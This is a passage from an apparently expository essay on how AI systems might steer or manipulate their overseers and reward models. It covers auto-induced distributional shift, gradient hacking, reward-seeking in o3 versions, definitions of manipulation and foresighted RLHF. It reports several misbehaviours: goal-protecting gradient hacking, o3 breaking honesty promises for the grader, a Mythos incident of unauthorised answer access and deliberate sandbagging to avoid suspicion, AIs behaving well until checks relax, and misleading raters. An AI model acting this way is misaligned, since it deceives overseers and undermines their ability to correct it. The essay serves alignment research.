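*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that developers can lose this protection without changing the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues noted that the same problem arises with human feedback, because a system can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

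Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. The discount factor is zero, so an agent trained as intended should ignore the next round and defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions. With ordinary training, agents almost never cooperated.

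The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings. It trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, which counted as failing the test. The individual gradient steps were as short-sighted as before, but an agent that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when copies were selected. Failure became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. A second test gave similar results. In it, a learner predicted two numbers and could reduce its future errors by making a worse prediction now.

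Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed in three of five runs even without selection, with its discount factor also at zero. In those runs the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. When such an agent switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in every later round. Its estimate for defecting soon falls, and it returns to cooperating. The method ignores future reward, but because the agent tends to repeat its actions, its present reward depends largely on what it did before.

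Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people a topic raised their interest in it, and people who disliked what they saw visited less often. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the effect. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the results show how selection uses such an effect but don't measure its strength in real users.

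Their proposed remedy was context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so an agent that makes a sacrifice to improve its surroundings leaves the benefit to whichever agent comes next, often a rival. In the simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

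For an overseen AI, context swapping would mean rotating raters so that no version of the AI benefits from habits that raters picked up from it. The method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another. Training a single reward model on every rater's labels breaks that assumption, because one rater's habits then affect the rewards given to every version of the AI.

### How credit can cross the update in practice

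The most direct way for an AI to learn to steer its overseers is through long episodes with a user who adapts. Over a long conversation or a project lasting several days, a user's trust and standards can change many times. If developers reward the model for the user's satisfaction at the end, the early turns get credit for changing those standards, just as the extortioner's early moves did in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. Myopic training, which gives an action no credit for its later effects, is meant to prevent this, but the Q-learning result shows that setting the discount factor to zero isn't always enough.

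Retraining on deployment data is a less obvious way that a model could learn to steer its overseers. Suppose one version of an assistant flatters its users and another doesn't, and flattery gradually makes users more generous raters. The logs will then contain flattering replies with generous ratings and plain replies with stricter ones. A developer who pools the logs will credit each flattering reply with some of the generosity that earlier flattery produced. As with Q-learning, this credit comes from the correlation between how the model behaves now and how it behaved before, not from reward flowing backwards in time.

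A developer choosing among models plays the role of the selection step in population-based training. If the developer tests several versions on users for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings, this will favour any version that has made its users easier to please. The pressure is probably weak when developers compare a handful of versions a few times a year, since Krueger and colleagues saw the most failures with large populations and frequent selection. Automated testing of many versions on live users would strengthen it.

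In each of these cases, the training process rewards steering whether or not the model represents its overseer. In the remaining case, a model with a goal that outlasts the episode could serve that goal by influencing its overseer, even if training never rewards the result. The model would need to know that it is in training and have some idea of how its overseer learns.

### Gradient hacking

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme version of this route in 2019 and named it gradient hacking. He imagined a model that understands how gradient descent works and has a goal its developers didn't intend. The model would act so that training updates don't change that goal. It might check whether the goal had changed and perform badly if it had. Every small change to the goal would then raise the training loss, so gradient descent would keep the goal as it was.

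The main objection is that the reasoning behind such a scheme is also made of parameters, which the same gradient reshapes. A small example shows both sides. Let g stand for the model's goal, where 0 is the goal it is protecting and 1 is the one its developers intend. Let k be how severely the model sabotages its own work when g moves away from 0. The training loss is

L = (1 − g)² + k · |g|

When k is above 2, any small move of g away from 0 raises the loss, so the goal is stuck at 0. But noise in training keeps pushing g slightly off 0. Each time, the gradient with respect to k is |g|, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers k. Once k falls below 2, g starts moving towards 1. The defence would last only if the noise were tiny or if gradient descent somehow couldn't change k. Building such a defence is also harder than the example suggests, since the model would have to predict how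 each change to its parameters affects the loss. Researchers have begun to study whether models can resist their own training in less demanding ways.

Steering an overseer is easier in one respect, because the overseer's parameters lie outside the model and the gradient on the model doesn't change them. The model only needs to produce outputs that the overseer learns from. The objection still applies to the model's reasons for producing them. If an output gives up reward now for influence later, and training credits only the reward now, each update weakens the reasoning that led to it. Training is less likely to weaken reasoning that gives up no reward. When two answers would score equally well, training doesn't favor either, and a model could choose the one with the more useful effect on its overseer.

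### Seeking reward and steering the grader

A model already has part of what steering requires if it represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates it from reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles for points but had no concept of a reward model. A model that could cheat on a test but refrains because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

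Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preferences the model follows. Describing only one party's preference didn't work, because models tended to infer that the other parties shared it. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short coding tasks.

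They applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
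| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. Describing a grader that rewards honesty cut that rate sharply, so the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. Its tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding tests also rose over the run. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

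The effect hasn't appeared in every model tested. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, didn't find it when trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The variety of the training may matter. *Physics of RL* proposes, from a toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick specific to one kind of task helps only there. A narrower training run could therefore explain the Olmo 3 result, but so could other differences between the models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring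 which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help test such explanations.

Even a strong reward-seeker isn't steering its grader. Like a naive learner, it takes the grader's behaviour as given and adapts to it. To steer, it would have to choose outputs for their effect on what the grader rewards later, and have a reason to care about that later reward. The documents also described an automated code grader, which doesn't learn, so the model would have no learning to steer.

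The gap could narrow if the grader learns. A reward-seeker has a motive to influence its grader if it knows the grader will retrain on its outputs and it cares about reward after the retraining. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their measurement can't tell these apart, although the second kind has more reason to look beyond the current episode. A variant of their method could test for steering directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model to hold the same beliefs about what the grader rewards today but opposite beliefs about whether it will learn from today's outputs, then comparing what they do.

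One incident they cite, from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, comes closer to steering. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to control what an overseer would conclude. The benefit it expected, escaping notice, didn't depend on later training.

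## When does influence on an overseer count as manipulation?

The Mythos model submitted a worse answer to control what an overseer would conclude. But a model that explains its answer well also affects what an overseer concludes, and an overseer who learns from the explanation will judge later answers differently. Much useful work depends on this kind of influence. An AI tutor that chooses a pupil's next maths exercise would be worthless if it never changed what the pupil believed. Manipulation must therefore be narrower than influence on beliefs, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

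The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Recent work on AI mostly follows the first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, refers to "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". These definitions assume a human target. A reward model has no rational agency to bypass, but a policy can exploit the way the reward model learns.

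### Four axes and three cases

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the concept into four axes:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the system's reward in training. To check for this, a researcher can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the AI's action to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: the system reasons or plans about how the influence serves its objective. This makes no claim about consciousness. One sign of intent is that the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change.
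- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person fares worse than they would have without the influence.

One AI might show its working so that a rater can check it. Another might fill its answers with compliments to the rater. A third might behave well while a developer reviews everything it does, and stop once the developer relaxes the checks.

| | Shows its working | Flatters the rater | Behaves well until checks relax |
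|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if raters reward clear working | Yes, if raters reward compliments | Only if later gains count for the AI |
| Intent | Likely, since explaining well takes planning | Perhaps none | Yes, if good behaviour was a means to looser checks |
| Covertness | Low | Partial: the rater sees the compliments but may miss their effect | High |
| Harm | Usually none | Scores stop tracking quality | None until the checks relax |

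All three AIs can have an incentive to influence the overseer, so having one doesn't distinguish them. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation either, because a system may never learn to act on it. The incentive matters mainly because developers can change it.

Defining manipulation by intent gives some odd results. If raters score compliments highly, training will reinforce them even in a model that has no concept of a rater, and that model's flattery would not count as manipulation. An AI that explains itself well, however, probably does plan its influence. The LessWrong post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that an AI can't explain a new and unintuitive idea well unless it cares whether the listener ends up understanding. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if the definition drops intent, a system that did something covert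 and harmful once, while trying out random actions, would count as a manipulator.

Covertness is a better criterion, and Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, and those who know about it but don't accept it are being coerced. But it is hard to decide what the person has to know. A rater may not know how developers trained the AI that shows its working, but can see every compliment from the AI that flatters.

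Judging whether influence harmed a person requires a baseline. If the baseline is the person's initial state, every change appears harmful, even learning about recent news. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, someone has to decide whether that means a different AI or no AI at all.

An AI that waits for looser checks produces no wrong outputs before the checks change, so its record up to then is the same as that of an AI that goes on behaving well. A definition of manipulation that covers this case has to consider what the AI would do later as well as what it has done so far.

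### The same steering can help or harm

The post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* proposes measuring manipulation. The steering term can't serve as that measure on its own, though it seems a natural choice, because it doesn't distinguish manipulation from help. In the x, y game from earlier, subtracting 2x from the second player's payoff made the same steering harmful without changing how either player learned. This harmful version is an invented illustration, not a published result.

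A first player with full foresight also makes the same choice in both versions, and the second player's outcomes are then even further apart:

| | Second player's payoff, original | Second player's payoff, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Naive first player (x = y = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First player with full foresight (x = y = 1) | 0.5 | −1.5 |

An observer who watched both players learn, and even read every term in their gradients, couldn't tell which version of the game they were playing without knowing the second player's payoff.

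Game theorists call a payoff term like −2x "nonstrategic". *Decomposition of games* (2019) explains that this part of a player's payoff depends only on the other players' strategies. For games with a finite number of strategies, *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that changing only the nonstrategic part does not change the equilibria. The nonstrategic part can still determine whether those equilibria are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

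Overseers can face losses of this kind. Suppose a rater scores financial advice on how clear and confident it sounds, and clients lose money on it a year later. If nobody tells the rater about those losses, they depend on the AI's behaviour but don't affect what the rater learns. In a repeated game, the first player's moves can respond to the second's, so subtracting 2x could change the second player's learning. The example therefore applies best to losses that the overseer never gets feedback about.

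### Four candidate tests

Whether the overseer ends up worse off by its own standard is an imperfect test for manipulation. It separates the two versions of the game, but it misses manipulation that turns out well. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and someone uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He has manipulated her even though she is better off. Similarly, an AI might hide its doubts to get a rater to approve an answer that happens to be correct. The test can also wrongly count honesty as manipulation, such as when a truthful report of a serious flaw stops a launch the developer badly wanted.

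Another test is whether the overseer would object if it understood what was happening. Anthropic gives its models a similar rule of thumb, that influence is suspect if the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or expects the person to be upset on finding out. This is practical because a model can apply it before acting. But people also object to legitimate influence. Someone who has asked not to hear any more arguments may resent another one, however sound it is. Influence can also remove the objection. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* notes that a brainwashed person would be happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. The test therefore has to use the overseer's view from before the influence, when the overseer may not yet know enough to judge.

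One possible test is whether the evidence justified the overseer's change of mind. This works for the first two AIs, because sound working, unlike a compliment, is a reason to trust an answer. It fails for the AI that waits for looser checks. Months of good behaviour are evidence of reliability, so a developer who responds by trusting the AI more is reasoning properly, even though the AI controlled which evidence existed. True statements can mislead in a similar way, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. A bad inference doesn't prove manipulation either, since a careless rater can misread an honest answer.

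Finally, manipulation might be influence that works only while it stays hidden. The philosopher Alan Strudler proposed a version of this as a sufficient condition, though not a complete definition. It correctly classifies the AI that waits as manipulative, because a developer who knew the plan would keep the checks in place. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people call them manipulative. A rater can also recognise flattery and still enjoy it. Some legitimate influence depends on secrecy too. A company might train raters to read more carefully by slipping in answers with known errors, which works only if the raters don't know which answers they are.

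Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, with no set of them both necessary and sufficient. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is more pessimistic, and suggests that the concept probably has no precise form that would be useful for AI alignment, partly because people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Both views may well be right about the everyday word, but an experiment on overseers still needs a criterion, and an imperfect one is usable if its errors are known.

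### When the overseer's standards change

The tests are harder to apply when the influence changes the overseer's own standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, and each θ has a corresponding reward function, R_θ. The AI's action at each step can change both the world and θ. The same event can be good under one reward function and bad under another, and the model has no rule for deciding which should count.

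In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Before he believes them, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and wants the AI never to do it, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he believes them, he rates it at +100 and wants the AI always to do it, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of ratings.

If an AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him loses it 100 on the first step and gains it 100 on each step after that. It breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead over any longer period. If only his final view counts, the AI benefits from converting him immediately. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this second case, since raters judge responses after reading them and a response can influence its own evaluation.

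| Whose preferences judge the outcome | What this permits |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Keeping someone as they are, even if they would later have changed their mind |
| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob, once later approval outweighs his early dislike |
| The person's at the end | Any influence that ends in approval |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Whatever those preferences favour, with no allowance for the AI helping them develop better ones |
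| An idealised version's | Whatever the ideal favours, once somebody has chosen the ideal |
| Every version's at once | Only what no version considers worse than the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out showing him the theories |

Judging influence by the person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent unwanted influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there, even though he rated every step at −10.

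Using idealised preferences as the standard avoids treating what the person wants at any actual stage of their life as decisive. But it isn't clear that reflection has a definite end point, or that everyone would like where it led. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises both worries, along with the more practical one that an AI serving someone's ideal self might refuse correction from the actual person.

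Overseers' standards can shift in the same way. Suppose a developer at first requires an AI to explain every step, but prefers short answers after a year of good results. The AI's work has got worse by the old standard and better by the new one. The developer may have learned that the explanations added little, or the AI may have taught the developer to stop checking. Carroll and colleagues found that they could make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable by changing the story while keeping the mathematics identical. Even a complete list of Bob's payoffs in both states is therefore not enough to tell whether the influence helped or harmed him, whereas knowing the second player's payoff was enough in the x, y game.

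*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that checking whether an AI satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how the change came about, for example whether people had considered all the information in front of them. This is probably the best approach for human overseers, but it has the same weakness as the evidence test, because the AI may have chosen that information.

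### A working test

From here on, manipulation means steering that leaves an overseer worse off than if the AI had ignored how its actions affect what the overseer learns. Whether the overseer is worse off depends on the standard it held before the steering began. For a reward model, which has no interests of its own, that standard is how accurately it predicts the preferences of the people it represents.

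In the x, y game, the second player gets 0 with a naive partner, so steering that player to −1.5 is manipulation and steering it to 0.5 is not. An AI whose explanations help a rater judge better passes the test, as does one that honestly reports a flaw, if it would have done so whatever the developer learned from the report. An AI that waits for looser checks before misbehaving fails, because if it had ignored the developer's learning, it would have misbehaved from the start, while the checks could still catch it. Whether flattery is manipulation depends on the AI's reason for it. An AI that flatters only to raise today's score is exploiting a weakness the rater already has, but one that flatters to make the rater more generous next month is manipulating the rater.

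The main advantage of this test is that experimenters can construct the baseline. They can train one copy of a model with credit for its effects on the overseer's learning and another copy without that credit, then compare how the overseer fares with each. This is harder with human overseers, who can't be returned to their starting state for the second run.

The test has several known gaps. It does not count trickery as manipulation if the trickery happens to benefit the overseer. It also does not count extortion, however unequal the split, if the victim still does better than it would have with a naive partner, as the extorted player who always cooperated did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS does count as a manipulator, since it left its partner worse off than a naive learner would have. The test also excludes accidental effects. A model that learned to flatter for immediate reward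 could lower its raters' standards without any steering, and the damage to oversight might be just as bad.

The most serious gap is that the test always measures harm by the overseer's earlier standard. Even if the developer had good reasons to stop asking for explanations, the change may still count as a harm. Deciding whether the developer learned something or merely stopped paying attention requires a separate judgement about which standard was better, preferably by someone the AI hasn't influenced.

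## What happens when an AI steers its reward model?

The steering term is easier to write down for a reward model than for a human overseer, because developers know what a reward model learns from and how it updates. Gauthier and colleagues wrote it down for iterative RLHF. The main result of their analysis is, surprisingly, that an AI goes wrong when it ignores its effect on the reward model and does better work when it takes that effect into account. But they assume that the labels are correct. If it can influence the labels, an AI with the same foresight is rewarded for misleading whoever provides them.

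### Splitting the gradient

The AI's policy leads, with parameters θ. The reward model follows, with parameters φ, by retraining on the policy's outputs. The policy maximises J(θ, φ), its average score minus the usual penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model minimises L(θ, φ), its average error on the outputs that the policy produces. If φ*(θ) stands for the reward model that results from retraining on policy θ, the policy's true objective is

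F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

The policy affects F directly, through what it writes, and indirectly, through the reward model. The chain rule gives one term for each:

∇F = ∇θ J + (∇φ J)ᵀ · dφ*/dθ

To find dφ*/dθ, note that retraining stops where the error is lowest, so the error's gradient there is zero:

∇φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0

This holds for every θ, so the derivative of the left side with respect to θ is also zero:

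H · dφ*/dθ + ∇φ∇θ L = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. It measures how sharply the error rises as the reward model moves away from its best parameters. Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting gives

∇F = ∇θ J − (∇φ J)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇φ∇θ L

The first term is the standard policy gradient, and the second is the steering term. Standard RLHF omits the second term because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains.

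The steering term has the same three factors as the one Foerster and colleagues derived for LOLA. It has a minus sign only because the reward model minimises an error, whereas LOLA's opponent maximises a payoff.

| Factor | LOLA | Iterative RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stake: what the shaper gains if the other learner changes | ∇θ² V¹ | ∇φ J |
| Leverage: how the shaper's behaviour alters what the other learns | ∇θ¹∇θ² V² | ∇φ∇θ L |
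| Distance: how far the other learner moves | η, the size of one assumed step | H⁻¹, a complete retraining |

The last row accounts for the gap between LOLA and full foresight in the earlier x, y game. H⁻¹ is 1 in that game, so the steering term is 1, compared with 0.5 for LOLA, and the leader chooses x = 1.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, derived the same gradient for leader-follower games in general. Their convergence results require the leader to learn much more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best response. In RLHF, the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, but the policy often goes through thousands of updates between retrainings of the reward model, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in the policy, and after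 thousands of updates the policy may face quite different incentives.

### How one output moves a reward model

An influence function estimates how far a model's parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They wanted to know how a model's predictions would change without a particular example, but retraining the model once for every example would have been far too slow. The influence function approximates the answer using derivatives:

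I(output) = −H⁻¹ ∇φ ℓ(output)

Here ℓ is the reward model's error on that one output. Suppose a reward model gives every output the same score, fitted to ten labels by least squares. The labels average 4, so the score is 4. An eleventh label of 15 has an influence of 15 − 4 = 11 and a weight of one tenth, so the estimated rise is 1.1. The actual rise is 1, to a score of 5. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the same approximation to language models.

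A policy affects retraining by changing how often it produces each output, which changes that output's weight in the training data. Gauthier and colleagues proved that the steering term is therefore an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward. A policy with full foresight learns as if each output earned

effective reward = score + ḡ · I(output)

The vector ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over everything the policy writes. Changing the reward model in this direction would raise the policy's scores fastest. The added term is positive if training on the output moves the reward model in a direction that raises these scores. The same result holds when the reward model learns from pairs of responses.

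The exact formula doesn't always favour accurate scores. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an output earns a bonus if training on it pushes the reward model towards overrating it. The bonus also depends on how that training changes the scores of other outputs. Suppose one weight in the reward model adds points to answers that are shorter than average and subtracts points from longer ones, and the policy mostly writes long answers. If the reward model overrates a short answer, training on that answer shrinks the weight. Long answers then lose fewer points, so the short answer earns a bonus despite being overrated.

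### Why standard training can collapse

A reward model's score for an output is the output's true value plus the model's error. Training a policy to maximize this score therefore rewards error as well as value. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, often in blind spots that the reward model's training data barely covers. Retraining the reward model on these outputs may correct their scores, but by then the policy has moved to another blind spot. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. The policy ends up producing poor outputs with high scores, and doesn't reach the result that a foresighted policy would have reached.

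They also describe retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. Retraining with correct labels can't do this directly, since training on an overrated output lowers its score. It could do so indirectly if the reward model is too small to fit everything, because fitting the policy's latest outputs may then make scores for other outputs less accurate.

Their simplest example shows how the loop can get stuck. An output is a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three contribute to its quality. The linear reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty on large numbers represents the penalty for drifting. In an idealised version of this example, the policy always makes its best reply, an output proportional to the weights. Training on that output multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the next output lies on the same line and the reward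 model never receives data from anywhere else.

Gauthier and colleagues proved that this policy settles past the best point on the line. With their simulation's settings and a typical random start, it settles where the true value is about 4 out of 10, while the best point has a true value of about 6. The reward model's score for the output there is almost exactly right. Its only error is about which changes would improve that output, and the policy never produces the data that would correct this error.

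A policy that anticipates retraining can avoid this trap. If full retraining makes the reward model's score match the label on whatever the policy writes, a policy that anticipates it is maximising the labels themselves. It then has nothing to gain from the reward model's errors, though it can still gain from errors in the labels.

### Correct labels and misled raters

The exact effective reward is impractical to compute, because H has a row and a column for every parameter in the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), uses three simplifications. It replaces H with the identity matrix, which treats the error as equally curved in every direction. It replaces ḡ with the gradient of the output's own score. It also uses the current reward model in place of the retrained one. For a reward model trained on squared error, the result is

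effective reward = score − γ · (score − label) · ‖∇φ score‖²

In this formula, γ is the weight of the correction, not a discount factor. The squared gradient norm measures how much a training step on an output changes that output's score. Because the norm is never negative, the correction always lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. The exact term does not guarantee this, as the short answer showed.

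Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 6, its correct label is 4, γ is 0.5 and the squared norm is 1. The effective reward is

6 − 0.5 × (6 − 4) × 1 = 5

For a linear reward model, the answer would also score 5 after one training step of size 0.5, so the policy gives up a point that it would soon have lost anyway.

Now suppose the answer misleads the rater into giving it a label of 8, although it still deserves a 4. The effective reward becomes

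6 − 0.5 × (6 − 8) × 1 = 7

This second case extends the formula. Gauthier and colleagues don't consider it, because their labels always come from a fixed measure of true value. But real labels may be easier to influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* that raters' feedback depends on predictions about an answer's consequences, and that the answer can influence those predictions.

An AI choosing between answers would face incentives like these, again with γ at 0.5 and a squared norm of 1:

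| Answer | Score now | Label it will get | Reward in standard training | Reward with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Flawed, and the rater notices | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Flawed, and the rater is fooled | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Flawed, scored lower, and the rater is fooled | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

When the rater notices the flaw, standard training favors the flawed answer and foresight favors the accurate one. In the last row, the rater misses the flaw and this reverses. Standard training favors the accurate answer because the reward model already gives the flawed one a lower score. Foresight favors the flawed answer because the rater's mistake will raise its score later. The reward model is then trained towards an 8 for an answer that deserves a 4. This makes it worse at predicting what people would prefer if they weren't fooled, which counts as manipulation under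 the previous section's working test.

The formula also requires the label before anyone has rated the answer. FPO's second version, called lookahead, estimates the correction from the reward model's recent changes. In its simplest form, the correction is an answer's current score minus its score under the previous reward model. A falling score suggests the reward model had been overrating the answer, and a rising one suggests the opposite. But a score can also rise because a certain style of answer misled raters. Lookahead would then give that style a further bonus, even if the AI had no concept of a rater.

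### Tests with a known true value

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO on toy problems where they could calculate an output's true value. In the main one, an output is a list of ten numbers, and its value peaks at 10 when the first two are 2.5 and the rest are zero. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Each of the 4,000 rounds had 15 policy updates and added five new outputs to the reward model's data. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the FPO policy settled at the peak. Runs with five random seeds gave similar results.

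The comparison is biased towards FPO because its correction contained each output's true value. The FPO policy could therefore improve by following the true value directly, whereas the standard policy received only scores. Some of FPO's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from anticipating the reward model's learning.

This experiment also tested an assumption in the derivation. The mathematics requires the reward model's error to be strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that retraining has one definite result. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature at 81 points during training, and the assumption failed at every one because the error curved downwards in at least one direction. They then found that replacing H with the identity matrix had changed the direction of the correction only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of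 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This is only partly reassuring because, without convexity, H⁻¹ may not describe where retraining ends up, so agreeing with it doesn't show that the correction is right. The check also varied only the treatment of H, so it didn't test the replacement of ḡ, which guaranteed a penalty for overrated outputs.

### A test on a language model

The larger experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the labeller. Each of 500 iterations went as follows:

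1. The policy wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt, each up to 32 tokens long, and the labeller wrote one answer for comparison.
2. Standard training chose the candidate with the highest score. FPO chose the one with the highest score after its correction.
3. The reward model trained on the labeller's preference between the chosen answer and the comparison answer.
4. The policy trained to make the chosen answer more likely.

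The relaxed version of FPO calculated its correction from the labeller's preferences, while the lookahead version estimated it from changes in the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues tested the trained models on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which invite a common misconception. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared pairs of answers without being told which model had written each one.

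| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

Lookahead is the fairer test of foresight, but the evidence that it improves on standard training is weak. The two tied on 46% of the questions. The p-value was 0.029 in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each model came from a single training run, so these tests measure variation between questions but not between runs.

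The relaxed version did much better, but it had the same advantage as in the toy problem: it used the labeller's preferences for all eight candidates, while standard training used only the preference for the answer it had already chosen. A useful control would give standard training the same preferences without the gradient factor. Lookahead correctly predicted whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a candidate about 93% of the time, so it mostly pushed in the right direction, but this wasn't enough to match the relaxed version.

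The relaxed model's caution may also have helped it. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the standard model answered 2%, while the relaxed model declined to give a figure. The judge was told to penalise confident falsehoods, which favours declining over guessing. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, so their general knowledge hardly differed.

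The labeller was also a poor stand-in for a person, because its preference depended only on how probable each answer's words were under the frozen model, not on whether the answer was true or useful. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare the trained models with the original one, so the results don't show whether standard training made the model worse. The results therefore support FPO as a possible improvement but don't show that it prevented a collapse.

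Finally, the experiment trained only the last layer of the reward model. With the other layers frozen, the error is convex in the last layer's weights, so this set-up fits the theory better than the toy problem did. Developers who retrain a whole reward model would lose this convexity.

### When retraining works without foresight

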